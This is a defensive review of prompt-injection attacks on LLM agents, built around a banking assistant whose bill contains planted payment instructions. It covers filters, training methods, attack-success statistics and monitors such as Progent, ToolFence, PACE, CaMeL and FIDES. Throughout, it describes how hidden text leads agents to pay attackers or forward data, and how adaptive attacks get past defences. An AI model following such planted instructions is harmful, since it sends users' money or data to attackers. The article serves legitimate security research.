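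New attacks are harder to detect. Hashmi and colleagues used data from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant in two phases. They trained a model to predict which emails would get past the challenge's defences. Its F1 score was 0.821 when they drew the training and test emails from the same pool, but 0.457 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. The lower score is the better guide to how a filter would perform in use, because attackers will write new attacks after it is trained. Hashmi and colleagues also tested five ready-made detectors, not including PromptGuard or PIGuard, at settings meant to keep false alarms rare. The best had an average F1 score of 0.216.

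The same challenge shows that getting past a filter isn't enough for an attacker. Of roughly 460,000 submissions, 46.8% got past the defences but did not lead to a tool call. Only 0.72% achieved the attacker's whole goal, though that is still more than 3,300 successful attacks.

### Training the model

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks the text that tools return. If a user asks the model to pay an electricity bill and the bill contains an instruction to make a second transfer, the model should make only the payment the user requested. The training examples of such conflicts are generated automatically.

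GPT-4o-mini, an early model trained to ignore instructions hidden in tool results, was still easy to attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on two benchmarks in which existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well the same approach works in current models.

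SecAlign teaches the model by contrast. Each training example is a triple, which for the banking assistant might look like this:

1. Input. The customer's request to pay the bill, together with a bill that contains planted text asking for a different payment.
2. Desired response. The agent pays €84.20 to the electricity company.
3. Undesired response. The agent makes the payment that the planted text asked for.

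Ordinary fine-tuning would use only the input and the desired response. Preference training uses both responses, and teaches the model to make the desired one more likely and the undesired one less likely. SecAlign does this with an algorithm such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the following loss for each triple:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

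Here x is the input, y⁺ the desired response and y⁻ the undesired one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes from the original model.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct payment and halves that of the attacker's payment, the value in the brackets becomes log 2 − log ½ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. With β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Over many triples, training makes the response that serves the user more probable relative to the one that serves the attacker.

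A bank can't train a model this way if it rents the model from another company, because the training changes the model's parameters. It would have to rely on the model's maker or run an open model such as Meta SecAlign, which has an improved version of the defence built in. Ji and colleagues report that Meta SecAlign is about as useful as closed commercial models. But they also found that defences fail partly because fine-tuned models generalise poorly. A model may learn to reject attacks like those in its triples and still follow an unfamiliar one. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that beat spotlighting, PromptGuard and Meta SecAlign more than 90% of the time.

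### Why developers use these methods anyway

Despite these weaknesses, the methods are easy to adopt. The bank can mark outside text by editing a prompt and add a filter as one extra step. A trained model needs no extra component. The bank does not have to redesign the agent or decide in advance which payments to allow.

The methods can also substantially reduce successful attacks. Anthropic runs what it calls probes in many of its products to inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In coding tests with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting, the probes reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5. On an earlier test of browser use, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

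The probes help less consistently when the agent operates a computer through its screen. There, they reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. The extra scenario may well be due to chance, but the probes clearly did not make the agent safe.

### One attempt and many

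An attacker who fails once can often try again. Anthropic's coding test for Opus 5 used Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking and no probes, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded (about 45 out of 8,000), but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would be expected to break about 27 scenarios. The actual successes fell in fewer scenarios. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. A low average success rate may therefore hide a few tasks in which an agent is quite easy to hijack, and a bank couldn't tell from the average whether paying bills is one of them.

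Older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would have been about 99%, so here too some targets resisted much better than others.

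Narisetty and colleagues say these figures come from coding environments, but The Decoder attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes that benchmark as a test of tool use, run with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. One version also includes attacks in the user's own prompt, so the figures may overstate the risk from planted text alone. The card reports a separate coding test, in which Shade's attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

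| Model | Test without added safeguards | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Shade, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older tool-use benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 |

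The newer model looks easier to attack in the coding rows, probably because Shade improved. Gray Swan designed Shade to keep learning from the models it attacks. Results from an adaptive test like this are therefore hard to compare from one year to the next, even if the test keeps the same name.

For the same reason, an attack success rate of zero can be temporary. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in its computer-use test, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that for its successor, Opus 4.6, the attack success rate on a screen-based system was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Either the attacks had improved or the model had become less resistant, but the figures don't show which.

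Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the auto mode result as a possible breakthrough. It is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, no failures in 129 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. Auto mode also includes a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the model and the input filter.

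A model's resistance to hidden instructions in one setting does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in the coding test, compared with 29.7% in the browser test.

### The newest models and the developers' own claims

Differences between models can matter more than the choice of filter. On the Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Its developers chose these attacks because they worked across several models. Anthropic, other AI companies and two government institutes helped to build the benchmark. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include employees of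 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports later results from Gray Swan's tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models were close behind Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

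Cheaper models are getting closer to frontier models in resisting hidden instructions, which matters because developers often use them for routine work. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). However, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 resisted attacks better on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, and most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen.

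These figures are all consistent with OpenAI's statement of December 2025, which Narisetty and colleagues quote, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic similarly warned that determined attackers with enough time would probably do better against Opus 4.5 than its tests suggested. It also argues that its adaptive tests favour attackers, because real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. That argument is reasonable for a single well-monitored agent, but weaker when many agents run on the same public model, since an attacker can first practise on a private copy of a similar agent.

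An attacker can also reach many agents with the same planted text. If 10,000 customers' assistants each read a bill containing that text, and 0.2% followed its instructions, about 20 customers would lose their €84.20.

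## Can access rules limit which tool calls are allowed?

A bank could prevent many of these losses even if the model remained just as easy to fool. Before the runtime executes a proposed call, ordinary code can check it against a policy, a set of rules that specify which tool calls are allowed and with which arguments. This check is deterministic, meaning that the same call always gets the same result, however persuasive the text in the bill was.

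### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The approach is much older than LLM agents. Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions it needs for its current task, so an assistant that is summarising emails shouldn't be able to send money. Narisetty and colleagues trace this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work, along with fail-safe defaults, which here means blocking any call that no rule allows.

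Security engineers call the component that enforces such rules a reference monitor. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every call, and the agent has no other way to act.
- The agent can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

The requirements also help locate weak points. If the assistant has a built-in tool that bypasses the monitor, the monitor doesn't check every call. If a model writes the rules, the checking code may be short, but nobody can verify in advance that the rules will be right.

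### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a reference monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool. It can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. It can also name a fallback, which is what happens when Progent blocks a call. A short policy for paying the electricity bill might look like this:

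| Effect | Tool | Condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read a file | The file is the December bill | None |
| Forbid | Send a payment | The amount is above €150 | Ask the customer |
| Allow | Send a payment | The recipient is the electricity company's account | None |

When the agent proposes a call, Progent works through these steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the agent wants to call.
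2. It tests the forbid rules. If the call meets a rule's conditions, Progent blocks it and runs the fallback.
3. It tests the allow rules. If the call meets a rule's conditions, it goes through unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

The €84.20 payment to the electricity company is below the limit and has the right recipient, so it goes through. If planted text makes the agent try to pay the attacker's account, no payment rule applies and Progent blocks the call. A €500 payment triggers the forbid rule even if it goes to the electricity company, and the customer has to decide. The policy has no rule for email, so the agent can't email anything to a stranger either.

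Besides asking the user, a fallback can stop the agent or return an error message. Progent normally returns a message that explains the block and tells the agent to continue the user's task in another way. An agent blocked from paying the attacker may therefore still pay the bill.

### A payment rule with no recipient

This policy depends on its condition about the recipient. If the rule allowed any payment up to €150, Progent would work as designed and still let the agent send €84.20 of the customer's money to the attacker, because only the recipient would be wrong.

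A model that writes the policy could easily omit the recipient, since the customer's request doesn't name one. Shi and colleagues tested a version in which a careful person reviews the model's rules, assuming this person would never allow the payment tool without restricting the recipient. Attack success on AgentDojo was zero with the reviewer and 1.0% when Progent accepted the model's rules automatically. The reviewer also removed other unsuitable rules, so missing recipient restrictions may explain only part of the difference.

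*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) provides more direct evidence that arguments matter. Its monitor checks both the tool and its sensitive arguments. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, attacks on part of Agent Security Bench succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% without the argument checks. The checks lowered the agent's task completion rate under attack by only 0.7 percentage points.

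### Policies that change during a task

Because nobody can write a policy by hand for every possible request, Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content.

That policy may be too strict. For example, if a customer asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the model can't know which tools the task needs until the agent has read the list. Progent lets the model propose policy changes as the task proceeds. The model first decides, without seeing a call's result, whether the call is likely to require a change. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if it decides that a change is likely.

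The result may contain an attacker's text, so Progent compares the new policy with the current one before applying it. Shi and colleagues call the change a narrowing if the new policy allows no calls that the current one blocks. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion, which needs approval.

A program called an SMT solver makes the comparison by searching for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If the payment limit drops from €150 to €100, no such call exists. If it rises to €200, P′ allows a €180 payment that P doesn't, so the change is an expansion. The solver uses logic rather than a model's judgement, so planted text can't make it misclassify a change.

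This guarantees that the agent never gains a permission without approval, but a narrowing can still help an attacker if the first policy is too broad. Suppose the first policy allows payments to anyone, because the model doesn't yet know the recipient. Planted text in the bill then misleads the model into restricting payments to the attacker's account. Since the first policy already allowed payments to that account, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it without asking anyone. If the first policy had allowed no payments, allowing payments to that account would have been an expansion, which the customer could have refused.

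### What Progent achieved in its developers' tests

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% when GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user, so the restriction on expansions did not contribute to the main results. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a real user would have had few to approve.

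On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining attacks used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

Progent also helps models that already resist injection. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta SecAlign. Attacks designed to influence its policy updates succeeded only slightly more often. A small independent test by Narisetty and colleagues also found that Progent remained effective.

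The AgentDojo figures leave out two attacks that try to make a travel agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop these because the user's task allows the agent to book either hotel. It also can't stop false reports to the user, since they aren't tool calls.

### Conseca and trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system developed at Google that also has a model write a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and any other context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's name and a list of known email addresses. It never receives the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy for the rest of the task.

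In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The generated policy allows emails from Alice to addresses at her employer if the subject contains the word "urgent", and forbids deleting any email. Each rule comes with a short explanation so Alice or an expert can check whether the rule makes sense.

The example also shows how generated rules can go wrong. The recipient pattern checks only that the address contains the employer's domain, not that the address ends with it, so it would also accept some outside addresses. The explanation doesn't mention this. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such patterns are complicated and suggest a simpler rule language.

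In a test on 20 office tasks, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 12.0 tasks on average with Conseca, compared with 14.0 without a policy. Some of the extra failures happened because Conseca blocked a step that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way. The security test used one planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out urgent emails. That result is sensible, but one planted email is little evidence of how Conseca would perform against a range of attacks.

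Keeping outside content away from the policy also limits what the policy can allow. For the electricity bill, the model can restrict payments to the right account only if the trusted context includes that account, for example in the bank's list of the customer's past recipients. If the company is new to the customer, the model has to either allow payments to anyone or block them all. Writing the policy adds a few seconds to each task, although a developer could store policies for common requests.

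### Checking where an argument came from

A bill from a new company is easier to handle if the monitor has a record of where each argument came from (its provenance). The rule can then require the account number to come from the bill, without specifying the number in advance.

ToolFence does this. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and a list of tools that the developer has reviewed. It writes a set of permissions, each of which names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it and specifies the source of each argument:

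- The value must come from the user's request or from a trusted record.
- The value must appear in the result of a particular earlier tool call.
- The agent may choose the value freely, if it isn't sensitive.

For the electricity bill, ToolFence could allow payment only to an account number that appears in the bill. If an email tells the agent to pay an account that isn't in the bill, ordinary code blocks the payment. The permission covers only one use, so the agent can't pay again.

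If the agent needs a tool that the original permissions left out, a separate model reviews the request and can grant a limited permission. In the Llama 3.3 test, the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks under attack with these reviews and 35.8% without them, while the attack success rate hardly changed.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. One of the 16 combinations failed because the tasks were too long for the model, which left 15. ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in all 15. With Qwen3-max, the results were as follows:

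| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tools) | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB (attacks over many steps) | 76.3% | 29.4% |

Utility on AgentDojo without an attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time per case from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, which separates planning from outside data, took about 82 seconds.

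Winning all 15 comparisons is limited evidence of how good the defence is. Two other defences also had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with every model, and the comparisons didn't include Progent or Conseca. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and nearly a third of those on AgentLAB still succeeded. In the AgentLAB attacks, an attacker spreads misleading records across many steps until a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task.

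A provenance rule also can't distinguish between two values from the same source. ToolFence's payment example assumes that the false account number comes from somewhere other than the bill. If the attacker puts the false number in the bill itself, both numbers come from the permitted source. A tool that returned the payee's account as a separate field might solve this for structured invoices, but a plain text file has no such fields. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in one banking task, where the user's own request contained the attacker's account number. All five unauthorised calls that their strictest rules allowed came from that task.

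### Two checks in PACE

The PACE system (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines provenance with a check on what each call would do. The paper argues that vetting a tool in advance isn't enough, because two tools with identical code can lead an agent to behave differently if their descriptions differ. Just before a call runs, however, PACE's monitor has access to the actual arguments, what the agent has read and what the user asked for.

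PACE builds a graph of how data has moved through the task. If untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful action, a path check looks for a way to break the connection, usually by blocking the call. A separate effect check determines whether the user's request authorises what the call would do, including its target, arguments and how often it may happen.

The path check is very strict on its own. When the agent pays the electricity bill, an account number from an untrusted file reaches a payment, so the check blocks the payment even if the bill is genuine. On a selection of AgentDojo cases, the check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but also reduced utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, but left utility at 64.6%.

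The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested can therefore restore a call that the path check has blocked, if the effect check approves it. This makes the agent usable, but the mathematical guarantee about paths no longer covers every call. The guarantee fully applies only to a stricter version, which they didn't test.

The more flexible version of PACE was tested with three models on eight benchmarks, which gave 79 combinations of model and attack type. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in three. The comparison included Progent on several benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the highest attack success rate for any type of attack was 0.0% with Qwen and 8.1% with a GPT-5.6 model, compared with 48.0% and 100% without a defence. With the same GPT model, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded on one version of InjecAgent.

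Across the full benchmarks, utility fell by at most 2.9 percentage points, but it can fall much more on particular tasks. In a smaller selection from AgentDyn, it halved from 66.7% to 33.3%.

In a small adaptive test on AgentDojo tasks, 21 of 30 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none succeeded against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at actions the user had not authorised, so the test doesn't show how PACE handles an attack that stays within the user's permissions.

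A developer who adopts PACE has to describe each tool's arguments and effects in a form the monitor can use. PACE refuses calls to tools without such a description, which is safe but makes adding tools from many providers laborious.

| | Source of the rules | Can permissions grow during a task? | Checks provenance | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, plus optional fixed rules | Yes, with approval | No | Little or no loss of utility |
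| Conseca | A model that sees only trusted context | No | No | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed instead of 14.0, and seconds per task |
| ToolFence | A model that sees the request and reviewed tools | Yes, after a second model's review | Yes | 1.63 times the running time, and 2 points of utility on AgentDojo |
| PACE | Code that uses the request and tool descriptions | No | Yes | Up to 2.9 points of utility on full benchmarks |

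### Sandboxes and permission prompts

A rule about a tool's name and arguments is less useful when the tool can do almost anything. Coding agents, for example, often have a tool that runs any command on the user's computer, so a monitor would have to work out what each command does before allowing it.

A sandbox instead restricts the program that runs the command. For example, the operating system might let the program write to one project folder but block its access to the network and the user's other files. These limits hold even if the monitor misunderstands the command. They also cover built-in tools, which Progent can miss when a user adds it to a finished agent without changing the agent's code.

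But a sandbox can't block the bad payment without also blocking the good one, because both €84.20 payments go through the same connection to the same bank and differ only in the account number. The bank would need both a sandbox to contain damage from code and a policy to control payments.

Agents can also ask the user for permission before they act. IsolateGPT, for instance, requires confirmation for potentially dangerous operations, such as sending data between applications or taking irreversible actions. Permission prompts let the user decide cases that no rule anticipated, and they don't require a policy for each task. However, the ToolFence paper cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept the vast majority of these prompts, which raises the problem of approval fatigue.

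The content of the confirmation prompt also matters. If the assistant asks whether it may pay €84.20 to an account number, most customers won't know whether the number belongs to the electricity company. A warning that they have never paid this account before would give them a reason to check.

### Hand-written or generated rules

Hand-written rules can be exact. For example, a bank can list the accounts it knows a customer trusts, and text planted in a bill can't add another account to that list. On Agent Security Bench, hand-written rules stopped the attacks that got past Progent's generated rules.

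Rules that have to cover every task are hard to set at the right level of strictness, though. Tsai and Bagdasarian also tested two fixed policies on their 20 tasks. One blocked every action that changed anything, and the agent completed none of the tasks. The other allowed everything except deletion, and the agent completed 12.2 on average but also forwarded emails when it shouldn't have. With Conseca's generated policies, the agent completed almost the same number of tasks, and the inappropriate forwarding was blocked.

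People also make mistakes when they write rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand remains error-prone even though Progent has tools for finding type errors and overlapping conditions. It also warns that a malicious tool result may cause Progent to loosen a policy when updating it. The solver detects this, but that helps only if someone then refuses the expansion.

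Combining handwritten and model-written rules makes more sense than choosing one. A bank has only a few tools that move money, so it can write and test the rules for them by hand. It can leave the rules for searching emails or reading files to a model, because there are too many possible requests to cover by hand and most mistakes do less harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise expect developers to keep expert rules or user confirmation for high-risk actions, such as unlocking a door.

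Progent applies fixed rules before model-generated ones, so a model can't permit a call that the bank has forbidden. But a fixed rule that allows a call also takes precedence. If the bank always lets the assistant list transactions, a generated rule can't withdraw that permission for a task that doesn't need it. Fixed rules for sensitive data should therefore mostly forbid calls.

For the electricity bill, the bank could block payments to any account that isn't on the customer's saved list unless the customer approves them when prompted. The customer would have to confirm a new company's account number once, ideally against a source other than the bill, and later payments to it would go through automatically.

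## Can planning be separated from untrusted data?

Access rules limit what a misled agent can do, but the model that chooses the tool calls still reads the attacker's text. A developer can instead redesign the agent so that this model never reads that text. The model first plans the task from the user's request. The bill can then supply values for the plan without changing its steps, just as the values passed to a parameterised query cannot change the query's structure.

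Researchers have developed four techniques for separating planning from untrusted data: making a plan in advance, writing it as code, having a second model read outside text, and labelling data. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines all four.

### Making a plan in advance

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, divide an agent into a central hub and a separate "spoke" for each third-party app. Every spoke has its own language model and memory, so a malicious app can't read what the user told another app. If a bank built its assistant this way, paying the electricity bill might go like this:

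1. The hub's planning model reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the available apps. It picks the banking app, with the file storage app to help.
2. The hub starts the banking spoke and, with the customer's permission, passes on the request.
3. The banking spoke needs the bill, so it sends the hub a request for the file in a fixed format.
4. The hub compares this request with its plan and asks the customer to allow it. If the plan didn't include the request, the hub adds a warning.
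5. The file storage spoke returns the bill through the hub, and the banking spoke pays it once the customer confirms.

If text in the bill causes a spoke to request the email app, the customer sees a warning because the plan didn't include email. The extra steps take some time. For about three-quarters of the queries Wu and colleagues tested, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than a similar agent without isolation.

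The plan does much less to protect the payment. Ji and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked IsolateGPT to refund the 10.00 that a friend had just sent. The hub made a sensible plan to list the recent transactions, find the friend's account and send 10.00 to it. One transaction contained planted text, and the agent sent 100.00 to the attacker's account. IsolateGPT allowed this because the plan included a payment after the list of transactions, and the system didn't check the payment's arguments against the plan.

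Checking the amount would have blocked that payment, since the plan specified 10.00. But it wouldn't have blocked a payment of 10.00 to the attacker, because the hub didn't have the friend's account number when it made the plan. The electricity bill has the same problem. A plan that consists only of "read the bill, then pay it" permits the theft of the €84.20.

IsolateGPT also separates planning from outside data less strictly than its design suggests. According to *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), it throws away the detailed plan and keeps only the list of apps. Another model in the hub then reads each app's result and decides what to do next, so a malicious result can still influence later steps. In tests with two apps that estimate taxi fares, a malicious one could make IsolateGPT return no fare or report a false fare for its competitor. It could also get its competitor left out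 of the plan, because the hub trusts the apps' descriptions.

### Writing the plan as code

ACE, the alternative that Li and colleagues propose, turns the plan into a short program that later results can't rewrite. The name stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases:

1. Abstract plan. A model that sees only the user's request invents the tools it expects to need, such as a file reader and a payment sender, and writes a program that uses them.
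2. Concrete plan. ACE looks for an installed tool to replace each invented one. It discards those with very different descriptions, and a model then judges each remaining pair separately.
3. Execution. Ordinary code runs the program. Each tool runs in isolation and receives only the data it needs.

The first model doesn't know which tools the user has installed, so a poisoned description can't influence the program's steps. A description can't get a competing tool excluded either, because ACE judges each pair on its own.

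The program uses a restricted version of Python. It can contain loops and "if" statements, but not constructs that make a program hard to analyse, such as a command to leave a loop early. ACE can therefore check how data could move through the program before running it. If the program could send the customer's transactions to someone who isn't allowed to see them, ACE rejects it. When several installed tools would work, ACE favours those with fewer privileges.

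Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent and the attacks that had worked against IsolateGPT. But ACE needs a model to choose the tools, and that model reads their descriptions. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, the task required a market data tool, and ACE chose an attacker's tool with a similar function. The program had the right steps but used the wrong tool for one of them. ACE also handles only one request at a time, so the user can't follow up on an earlier answer.

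Ordinary code can open the electricity bill, but it can't reliably find an account number in free text. A language model has to read the bill, and the developer has to make sure the model can't act on instructions in the bill.

### One model to plan and another to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models for this. The privileged model plans the task and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, but can't call tools. Between them is a controller, a piece of ordinary code that stores the untrusted text and refers to it by a variable name. For the electricity bill, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

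1. The privileged model asks for the file. The controller opens it, stores the text as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 exists.
2. The privileged model asks for the account number and the amount in VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its answers as VAR2 and VAR3.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to pay VAR3 to VAR2. The controller fills in the values and calls the payment tool.

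If the bill contains an instruction to make a second transfer, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send money. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is or how well the model was trained.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that the user's input is safe, which is false if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in malicious text.

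Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, developed a similar design called f-secure. Its planner writes one structured step at a time, and a security monitor controls which earlier results the planner can read before writing the next step. If the user asks for a summary of an outside document, the monitor withholds the document from the planner, and a separate model writes the summary. The planner can still adapt to results that come only from trusted sources, which makes f-secure more flexible than a design that fixes the complete plan in advance.

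Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls only untrusted data can't influence the steps f-secure takes. The proof assumes that the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover the data that the steps process, so planted text could still make a summary wrong.

In the dual LLM version of the bill example, planted text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number as VAR2. The privileged model then pays VAR2 as planned, without seeing the number. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the CaMeL researchers pointed out this flaw in his design. Their example was a user who wants to send a document to Bob, whose email address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can influence what the quarantined model extracts from the notes can have the document sent to another address.

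### Labelling data

To protect VAR2, the system has to record that its value came from an untrusted file. Information-flow control labels data by trust or secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the approach to a 1976 paper by Denning.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in a system from Microsoft called FIDES. In its simplest form, each piece of data has two labels:

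- Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U.
- Confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H.

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the label on the left to the one on the right. Trusted data may go into an untrusted document, but untrusted data may not go somewhere that requires trusted data. Public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one.

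When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both. This operation is the join, written ⊔. Suppose the assistant compares the customer's payment history, which is trusted and secret, with prices from a public website, which are untrusted:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The comparison is untrusted because part of it came from the website, and secret because part of it came from the payment history.

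The confidentiality label can also be a list of people who may read the data. If the customer, the bank and the electricity company may read the bill, but only the customer and the bank may read the transaction list, then a text based on both has this label:

{customer, bank, company} ∩ {customer, bank} = {customer, bank}

The assistant is not allowed to email this text to the electricity company. FIDES runs a deterministic check on the labels before each tool call. A typical policy allows a risky action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted, and allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

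If the whole conversation shares one label, these rules are very restrictive. After the agent reads the bill, everything it does counts as untrusted, so it can't pay anyone. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in variables, as in the dual LLM design, but only when showing a value to the planner would raise the conversation's label. For instance, in a list of transactions, the planner could see trusted dates and amounts, with variable names in place of the untrusted descriptions.

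Variables also let a policy set different rules for different arguments of the same call. The bank could require a trusted recipient for every email but allow the message to include text from a website.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares it with an ordinary agent, with and without checks on the labels:

| | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
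|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

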